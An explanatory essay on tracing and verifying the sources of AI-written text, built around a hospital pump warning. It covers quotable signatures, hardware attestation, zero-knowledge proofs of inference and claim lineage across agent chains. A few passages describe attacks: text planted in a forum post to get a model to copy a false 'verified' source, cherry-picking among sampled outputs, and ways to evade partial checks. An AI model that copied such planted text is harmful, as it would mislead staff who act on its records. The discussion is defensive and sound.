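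The EU's AI Act deals more with whether AI use is disclosed than with whether the text is true. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, with an exception for systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. A tool that corrects spelling in the manufacturer's notice would probably qualify for the exception, but one that turns "may overheat" into "overheat" has changed the meaning. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The pump text is internal, so that duty probably wouldn't apply.

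Courts have reached different results. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the output. A hospital that expects nurses to act on its summaries would find that defence harder to use.

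In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI over a false claim by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. The two rulings differ partly because Walters wanted damages, which required proof of fault, whereas a German court can order a company to stop spreading a false statement without finding fault.

An older Canadian decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes closest to the hospital's position because it concerns an organisation whose chatbot misstated a document. A passenger relied on the airline's chatbot for the rules on bereavement fares. The chatbot got them wrong but linked to a page that stated them correctly. A British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the passenger had no reason to know that one part of it was more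 accurate than another.

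## What cryptography can prove about a transformed text

Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rules, but the passenger had to open the page to see them. The hospital's assistant could instead print the manufacturer's own sentence beside its summary. An ordinary signature can be checked only against the whole notice, so the nurse's software would need the full text to verify that one sentence. The manufacturer can avoid this by signing the notice in a way that lets anyone quote a sentence that can be verified without the rest.

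### Quotations that keep their signature

*Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes* (Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues, 2022) does this with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose the full notice has eight sentences. The fifth is "Batch 7 may overheat above 35 °C." and the sixth is "The cause is not confirmed."

1. **Hash each sentence.** This gives eight hashes, h₁ to h₈.
2. **Hash the hashes in pairs.** For example, h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Eight hashes become four, then two, then one, the root.
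3. **Sign the root.** The manufacturer signs only this value.
4. **Quote a sentence.** Anyone can copy the fifth sentence and attach the signed root and three hashes: h₆, h₇₈ and h₁₋₄. This doesn't require the manufacturer's private key.
5. **Check the quotation.** The nurse's software hashes the quoted sentence to get h₅, then works its way up the tree:

h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆),  h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈),  root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

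If the result equals the signed root and the signature verifies, the sentence comes from the notice. Changing "may overheat" to "overheats" would change h₅ and therefore the root. A one-sentence quotation from a document of 1,024 sentences would need only ten hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many values as the one below.

In this simple version, an attacker could pass off the gibberish string h₇ ‖ h₈ as a sentence, because it would still lead to the correct root. Boyar and colleagues prevent this by adding one marker to a sentence before hashing it and a different marker to a pair of hashes.

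Their scheme is closely related to redactable signatures, which let someone remove parts of a signed document without invalidating the signature. Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng (2001) and Johnson, Molnar and colleagues (2002) introduced these. A student could use one to remove their date of birth from a signed university transcript before showing it to an employer. Redactable signatures must also keep the removed text secret, which a plain hash doesn't guarantee. If the hospital's log had a line with a patient's name, someone could hash every name on a list and look for a match. Adding a random value, or salt, to each line before hashing prevents this.

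Some redactable signatures hide where text was removed. Boyar and colleagues consider this harmful for quotations. Their scheme lets a reader see where the quoted words appeared in the original and whether any text between them was left out.

A visible gap would help the nurse, because a true sentence can mislead without the sentence after it. The quotation "Batch 7 may overheat above 35 °C." still verifies when "The cause is not confirmed." is left out. Her software could warn her that more text follows, but it couldn't recover that text from the hash h₆.

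The manufacturer can prevent this omission by treating the two sentences as one unit when it builds the tree. In Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng's more flexible solution, the signer attaches an extraction policy that specifies which parts others may remove. A later implementation marks each part 1 if a quoter may remove it and 0 if not. The signature covers the marks, so nobody can change them, and verification fails if a required part is missing. *A Hierarchical Extraction Policy for content extraction signatures* (Bull, Squire and Zheng, 2004) develops such policies further.

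No signer can foresee every misleading use. If the assistant printed the manufacturer's warning next to the log entry about two replaced pumps, the nurse might conclude that those pumps had overheated, although the log doesn't include a reason for the replacement.

Cryptographers have generalised this idea to other changes. If there is a precise test for whether a new text is an acceptable version of the original, a scheme can in principle let anyone derive a signature for texts that pass. For quotations, the test is whether the words appear in the original. Nobody has such a test for faithful summaries, so other techniques instead prove how a computer produced the text.

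### Signed statements from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running inside. The processor hashes the code and configuration loaded at startup and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The signature also covers a fresh random number from the outsider, called a nonce, so nobody can reuse an old signature.

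The hardware has to sign more than the starting code for its signatures to cover a particular answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses three signed statements. One identifies the model by a hash of its weights, another fixes the hashes of the inputs before the computation starts, and the third links the model, inputs and system prompt to the output.

With statements like these, the hospital could show that a program with a known hash ran a known model on the notice, the post and the log, and returned the pump text. The program could also check the manufacturer's signature before passing the notice to the model. The nurse would then have evidence that the notice was genuine and that the model received it. Neither the hospital nor its provider could offer that evidence alone.

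She would still have to trust several parties:

- **The chip maker.** If someone extracted a processor's signing key, they could sign reports about runs that never happened. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) formally defines what the hardware has to guarantee, including that nobody can forge a report on a combination of program, input and output that never occurred. The paper treats this as a property of the hardware and builds on it.
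- **Whoever reviewed the program.** A program that silently drops the last page of every document has a perfectly valid hash.
- **Whoever set up the system.** *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that a report identifies the model version only if the system hashes the model file too, which not all deployments do.

Large companies are working on this for AI. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools for protecting model weights and users' data. But a system can keep the nurse's question secret without giving her a signed statement about the answer.

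### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show what its model did, without relying on a chip maker. In such a proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains. Here the statement is that a model with certain weights, given a certain prompt, produces a certain text. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The nurse's software can then check the proof using only the commitment, the prompt and the text.

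The check takes much less work than running the model. A classic test of matrix multiplication, which makes up much of a model's arithmetic, shows how this is possible. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix is 1,000 by 1,000. Calculating C the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a column r of 1,000 random numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes three million.

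Proof systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number p. If p is about two billion and C is wrong, the two sides match with probability at most one in two billion. But an entry wrong by exactly p would go undetected, because it leaves the same remainder. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) rules this out by proving limits on the size of every number.

Sable and similar systems use random tests to check the whole computation, including steps that aren't multiplications. The prover's software commits to the intermediate results with hash trees, then derives the random numbers for the tests from a hash of those commitments. The prover doesn't know the numbers until it has committed to its results, so it can't adjust the results to fit them.

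In 2024, a system called zkLLM took under fifteen minutes to prove that a model with up to 13 billion weights had computed its output correctly. Two systems from November 2026 handle larger models: FlashProve, from Anthropic and its partners, and Sable, from Solberg at MoonMath.ai.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B |
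| Text covered | One inference | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving speed | 388 seconds | About 110 tokens per second | 92.5 seconds |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The hardware and tasks differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

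Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its model takes to process the text. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, which a hospital could afford for an important summary.

Other systems save work by checking only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and reports one run with a 70-billion-weight model. If a system checked 8 of 80 layers at random, tampering with a single layer would go undetected 90% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI* opens only the values along a path through the network, and its software can check them in about 12 milliseconds.

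A zero-knowledge proof can still reveal some information about a model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and that the time it takes to create a proof could leak information about the weights. Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's weights, so he recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

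The proofs also apply to modified models, because both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This avoids the rounding differences that can change an ordinary model's answer. Sable's version chose the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection, and scored 81.8% instead of 83.2% on a broad multiple-choice test. For FlashProve, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of the model matched the whole-number version's top choices at every token. The hospital would therefore have to use the whole-number model to write the summary, and couldn't add a proof to one that an ordinary model had already written.

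Proofs also differ in how much of the answer they cover. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one token per request. It can check every token of a reply, but under a looser rule than requiring the most probable token each time. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short. The nurse might then receive "Batch 7 may overheat above 35 °C." with a valid proof, even though the model had gone on to write that nobody had confirmed the cause. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the point where it stops.

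Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype. Ticong notes that the company hasn't announced plans to build it into its commercial services. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, formally verified protocol and running code all match.

### Choosing among random answers

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a proof has to fix or record the random numbers too. Suppose the model drops the word "may" in 1% of its summaries, and the hospital prefers a stronger warning. If the hospital generates 500 summaries, it has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one without "may". It could publish that summary with a valid proof.

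Sable prevents a provider from doing this by deriving the random numbers from a value that the client chooses. FlashProve avoids the problem by using no randomness. Neither method would stop the hospital, which is the provider's client, from trying many values or rewording its instructions and showing the nurse only the result it likes. To rule that out, someone else would have to choose the random value, and the hospital would have to commit to its instructions in advance or publish every attempt.

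### What a valid proof would leave open

Suppose the hospital gives the nurse a valid proof for the pump text, using either protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof. She would learn that this model produced this text from these inputs. The text would still contain "overheat" instead of "may overheat", as well as the unsupported sentence about alarms. A proof that the model followed its weights exactly can't show that the summary is faithful.

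The proof also wouldn't show which inputs affected the output. The hospital could prove two runs, with and without the log, and publish both results. That would stop anyone from inventing the numbers in a removal test, but the test would still miss duplicate sources and facts the model already knew.

A proof is better at showing what the model didn't receive. If the hospital reruns the model on only the notice and the log, a proof that covers the complete context shows that the forum post wasn't in it. The earlier method of rerunning the model on trusted documents depends on excluding everything else, and the nurse would no longer have to trust the hospital's claim that it did so.

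She would still have to trust the hospital not to withhold anything relevant. If the manufacturer sent a correction yesterday and the hospital left it out, the proof would still verify. Committing to the inputs before the run doesn't help, because the hospital could leave the correction out of the commitment.

### Prose with signed quotations attached

For most summaries, a more practical option is to let the model write freely and attach signed quotations. The model selects sentences by number, and ordinary software copies them and adds the hashes. The model then can't alter a quotation, though it can still choose the wrong one. A search found no published system that attaches quotations signed in this way to a language model's output, but the necessary components exist.

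| Assistant's text | Attached quotation | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| "P-40 pumps from batches 7 and 8 overheat in warm rooms" | Notice: "Batch 7 may overheat above 35 °C. The cause is not confirmed." | The manufacturer's signature |
| | Forum post: "batch 8 overheats too" | Only that the words match the hospital's saved copy |
| "the hospital has replaced two" | Log: "Staff replaced two batch 7 pumps." | The hospital's signature |
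| "Overheating can stop an infusion without an alarm." | None | Nothing |

This works only if the manufacturer signs its notices with a hash tree. With an ordinary signature, the hospital would have to attach the whole document, which is easy for an eight-sentence notice. Hash trees are more useful for long manuals and for logs that contain patients' names.

With the quotations in front of her, the nurse can see that the assistant dropped "may" and that only an anonymous post mentions batch 8. She still has to decide whether that post is reason enough to stop using a pump, and to find out whether the manufacturer has said anything about batch 8 that the assistant didn't quote.

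## Carrying lineage through several models

The next reader of the pump text may be another model. Suppose the text passes through three more agents at the hospital:

1. A second agent merges the pump text with a summary from the maintenance department, "Users report overheating in batch 8 of the P-40." It writes: "Two hospital summaries confirm that P-40 pumps from batches 7 and 8 overheat."
2. A third agent stores this sentence in a shared memory.
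3. A month later, a fourth agent, which manages equipment, finds the sentence and has to decide whether to take every batch 8 pump out of use.

The maintenance department had only read the same forum post. Nobody has confirmed anything about batch 8, but the fourth agent can discover this only if the sentence it receives includes enough of its lineage.

### What the last agent can check

If the fourth agent receives only prose, it can judge little beyond whether the sentence is plausible. It can't open the sources, because the phrase "two hospital summaries" doesn't identify them.

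If the sentence arrives with links to the two summaries, it would pass an audit of citation accuracy, because both links work and both summaries support the claim about batch 8. But each link goes back only one step. To reach the forum post, the agent would have to follow the summaries' own links, if they have any, and the post may have changed in the meantime.

The third possibility is a structured record for each claim. The stored sentence makes a claim about each batch, so it needs two records. The one for batch 8 might look like this:

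```
claim:      "P-40 pumps from batch 8 overheat."
source:     forum post; address; hash of saved copy
quotation:  "batch 8 overheats too"
status:     unverified; one anonymous report
steps:      assistant wrote the pump text            hash
            maintenance agent wrote its summary      hash
            second agent merged the two              hash
            third agent stored the result            hash
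links:      both summaries had the post as input     logged by software
            the quotation supports the claim         asserted by second agent
```

The last two lines record who asserted each link, because some links are more reliable than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, distinguishes links that software logs during a run, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent itself declares, such as a citation. The survey rates declared links as the weakest.

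With this record, ordinary software can check whether the saved post matches its hash and contains the quotation, and whether each agent started from the text the previous one produced. The fourth agent can see that the claim is unverified and ask a person before it acts.

The record for batch 7 would contain the manufacturer's words, "may overheat above 35 °C", next to the claim that the pumps overheat. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of error, in which a claim derives from a source that doesn't support it. Comparing hashes can't reveal this error, and the fourth agent also can't tell whether an earlier agent left out a source.

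### One source counted twice

The word "confirm" in the stored sentence is an example of false corroboration, which is counting two summaries of one source as two sources. Suppose forum posts like this one are wrong 40% of the time. Two independent posts would both be wrong only 16% of the time. Two accurate summaries of a single post are both wrong whenever the post is, so the second summary adds no evidence.

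Shared source identifiers show when summaries rely on the same source. If both summaries list the same post as their source for batch 8, the combined list has one entry. The fourth agent's software should count the entries in that list, not the texts that repeat the claim.

The record includes the post's address as well as a hash of the page, because a hash alone isn't enough to identify a source. If the maintenance department saved the page a day later, after someone had replied to the post, its copy has a different hash. A supplier's bulletin that repeats the manufacturer's warning has its own address and hash, so it looks like an independent source unless someone has recorded that the supplier copied the warning.

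Claims that come from a model's weights are harder to detect. If the same model wrote both summaries, it could add the sentence about alarms to each. The records would list no source for it either time, but a reader might still take the repetition as confirmation. Listing the model's name and version with each step would at least show that one model wrote both summaries. Two different models could also have learned the claim from the same manual, and the records would not show that.

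Agents can even corroborate their own claims. If the fourth agent withdraws the pumps and reports, "Batch 8 withdrawn because of overheating," the third agent may store that report too. Next month the report looks like new evidence against batch 8, although the list of steps would show that it came from the same forum post.

### How errors accumulate

Each hop can damage some of the links between claims and sources. If every hop keeps a share q of the links correct and errors are independent, the share that survives n hops is qⁿ. With q = 90%, five hops leave:

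0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59%

To keep 90% of its links after five hops, the hospital would need each hop to preserve about 98%. Merged claims are less likely to keep all their links because they depend on several. A sentence about batches 7 and 8 needs one link to the notice and another to the post, and both survive only 35% of the time (0.59²).

Errors are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Some claims, such as those with several hedges, may be hard for every agent. If all agents fail on the same 10% of links, the first hop breaks those links and the other 90% survive every later hop. An agent that goes back to the original documents could also repair a link that an earlier agent broke.

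But if each hop breaks a different tenth of the original links, only 50% survive. Even fewer could survive if the developer measured the 90% on original documents, because later agents work from text that earlier ones have already changed. When the second agent replaced the forum user with "two hospital summaries", it removed the words that could have led a later agent back to the post.

### A test with chains of five models

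In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Cao and Dou tested whether records like these help. They used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and chose claims that the available evidence could neither support nor contradict. Each claim passed through five agents in a row, and each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next. None received new evidence.

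In the text-only version, each agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the other version, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these in a structured format. The researchers used five small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B). They ran chains with the same model at every stage and a mixed chain with one stage for each model, and repeated every run three times.

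A classifier checked whether each output had the same meaning as the original claim. It also estimated the share of details in the output that neither the claim nor the evidence supported. The table shows the results after the fifth agent.

| Chain | Same meaning, text only | Same meaning, with records | Unsupported details, text only | Unsupported details, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31% | 2% |
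| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% | 59% | 3% |

In the text-only results, the agents' errors were not independent. With the same model throughout, 74.7% of claims still had their original meaning after the first agent. If every later agent had preserved the same share, only 23% would have been left after the fifth, but 62.7% were. Most of the loss happened at the first agent. In the mixed chain, most of it happened at the fourth, Mistral, where the share fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. But Mistral always came fourth, so its position may have contributed.

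The improvement with records is large, but its cause is unclear. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of the record separately, and the structured format may have led models to copy the claim instead of summarizing it. In the mixed chain, the average difference in embeddings between the original claims and the first three models' outputs was 0.000, so these models probably copied the claims almost word for word. Copying preserves a claim as it passes between models, but no agent in this experiment had to merge two claims. The classifier could also penalize correct additions, since it would count a true fact from a model's memory as unsupported.

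### Copying a record correctly

Cao and Dou also measured whether each agent preserved its record. An output passed only if it met five conditions:

1. It was in the required format and contained a claim.
2. The support status matched the one the agent had received.
3. The source matched.
4. The evidence matched.
5. The transmission history and the number of steps were right for that stage.

| Chain | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
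|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | 90.5% | 84.3% | 91.9% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Five different models | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 64.6% | 99.9% |

Each percentage covers one stage, so the 99.9% at the end of the mixed chain is not the share of records that passed every stage. Cao and Dou don't report that share. For the mixed chain, it must be between 64.2% and 64.6%, because almost all the failures occurred at stage 4. For the chains with one model, it could be from 52% to 84%, depending on how many records failed at more than one stage. If failures were independent, it would be 60%.

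Even a perfect score would show only that the agents copied what they received. If the first record had wrongly named the manufacturer as the source for batch 8, five agents could have passed that error along and still met all five conditions every time. Cao and Dou say their check doesn't judge whether a claim is true.

### Who should keep the record

The software in this experiment already had the correct status, source, evidence and history, since it compared the agents' copies with them. It could have kept these fields itself and attached them to each output, and then Mistral's mistakes would have done no harm.

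If a model returns the record anyway, the record can go wherever text can go, including to an agent at another organization that can't open the hospital's database. The model can also revise the record to fit a new sentence, for example by lowering the status when it adds an unverified claim. But it may get one character of a hash wrong, and an attacker could write "source: manufacturer; status: verified" in a forum post, hoping that the model copies it into the record.

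If software keeps the record outside the model, neither a copying error nor a line in a forum post can change it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has a similar arrangement in its specification. *Tools* (2026) suggests that a server can store data such as a shopping cart and give the model a short identifier to pass along. The hospital could likewise store its records in a database and let the agents handle only labels such as R1 and R2. An agent could still lose a label or write the wrong one, but it couldn't change what R2 contains.

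The same page advises developers to state how long they keep such data, and gives 24 hours as an example. A claim in the shared memory would last longer than that, so the hospital should keep each record for at least as long as any text that depends on it.

Even when records are stored exactly, a person or program still has to choose which one belongs to a newly merged sentence. For example, the second agent might receive records for the notice (R1), the forum post (R2) and the hospital log (R3), then write that batches 7 and 8 overheat.

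| Who chooses | Records for the new sentence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software attaches every record in the context | R1, R2 and R3 | The log is irrelevant, and the lists keep growing with each merge |
| The model that wrote the sentence | Probably R1 and R2 | The model may name a source it didn't use, or omit one |
| Other software, by matching or rerunning | Whatever scores highest | It can miss duplicate sources and facts the model already knew |
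| A person | R1 and R2, after reading them | It takes time for every sentence |

I would store two lists of sources. Software would attach a full list of the records in the model's context, which requires only a log. The model would propose a shorter list, labeled as its own choice. If the manufacturer withdrew its notice, the hospital would search the full lists. The fourth agent would start with the short list because it is quicker to check.

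As with endorsement, a person should confirm the short list if the claim would change what staff do, preferably at the merge, when both summaries and their sources are available. Until they do, the merged sentence shouldn't have a better status than its weakest part, much as an output takes the integrity label of its least trusted input.

The choice would be easy if the second agent kept the manufacturer's warning and the forum user's report in separate sentences, because the warning needs only R1 and the report needs only R2.

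### What agent protocols can carry

The hospital's agents may come from different companies, so the records have to fit into the protocols that connect the agents. MCP mainly connects a model to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another. Both have fields that could hold lineage, but neither requires a result to include its sources.

| Field | What the hospital could put in it | When it is required |
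|---|---|---|
| MCP resource link | The address of the saved forum post | Never |
| MCP embedded resource | The text of the manufacturer's notice | Never |
| MCP structured content | A full record for each claim | If the tool declares an output format |
| MCP `_meta` | A record under the hospital's own field name | Never for sources |
| A2A artifact metadata | A record for each claim | Never |
| A2A extension | A record in an agreed format | If the extension's own rules require it |

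In MCP, the most useful option is structured content. A tool can declare a format that its results must follow, so the hospital could make the source and the quotation mandatory. The specification recommends, but does not require, that the client check the format. A result could pass that check and still name the wrong source.

MCP also has standard annotations for content, but they cover only its intended audience, priority and time of last change. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes `_meta`, a place for additional information, with reserved fields for linking the tool calls in one task. Those fields can show that the assistant ran before the second agent, but they don't connect any claim to a source. A server can also give its name and version in `_meta`, but the protocol doesn't verify them, and the specification warns against using them for security decisions.

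The hospital could define its own field in `_meta`, but software from other companies wouldn't recognize it, as Model Context Protocol (2026) points out in a blog post about annotations. The post also describes a draft proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for annotations about trust and sensitivity. The developer kapil8811 submitted code for this proposal, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, which includes attribution and carries annotations through a chain of tools. MCP's maintainers caution that a server can attach false annotations, so the annotations would help the fourth agent only if it trusted the server.

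The current MCP specification dates from July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version. A separate draft extension for file transfers includes an optional SHA-256 hash, which a tool can make mandatory. This would suit the saved forum post.

In A2A, an agent returns its finished work as an artifact. Google Cloud's *Artifact* lists an artifact's fields, which include an identifier, the content and optional metadata. According to the software library *a2a-protocol-types 0.3.2*, the content must have at least one part, while the metadata is optional and can hold anything. Metadata is still optional in *a2a_protocol_core 0.1.0*, a library for version 1.0 of the protocol.

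Two organizations could agree on an A2A extension that requires a source record. According to Aion's documentation, an extension can require a particular data format, but clients choose for each request whether to use the extension. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle that agents can work together without revealing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. A supplier's agent could therefore return a summary without naming its sources and still comply with A2A.

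### Records in existing systems

Several systems already implement parts of such a record. Wang and colleagues' survey describes AgentOps and AgentTrace, which keep structured logs of agents' actions. It groups PROV-AGENT with the W3C's PROV standard as work that records the sources of each piece of content. AgenTracer searches for the agent or step responsible for a failure. FIDES and CaMeL track untrusted data.

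Combining these systems wouldn't automatically produce a reliable record. A log can show that the second agent received the pump text, but we would still have to infer whether the text influenced what the agent wrote.

Wang and colleagues also found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance. Their catalogue has 25 entries, and they selected the literature by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed such a benchmark.

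The systems' descriptions don't mention signatures or other protection against later changes to the logs. If an outside contractor ran the maintenance department, the hospital would have to trust that the contractor hadn't edited its log.

The open-source system cMCP addresses this for individual tool calls. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it checks each call against a written policy inside protected hardware and produces a signed record that anyone can verify. The protection depends on attackers having no physical access to the machine. In a demonstration called TEE.fail, researchers extracted signing keys from fully patched systems with a device that cost less than $1,000.

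If the second agent fetched both summaries through cMCP, the hospital would hold signed evidence of those two calls. The fourth agent could still count the summaries as two sources unless the results also included the forum post's identifier.
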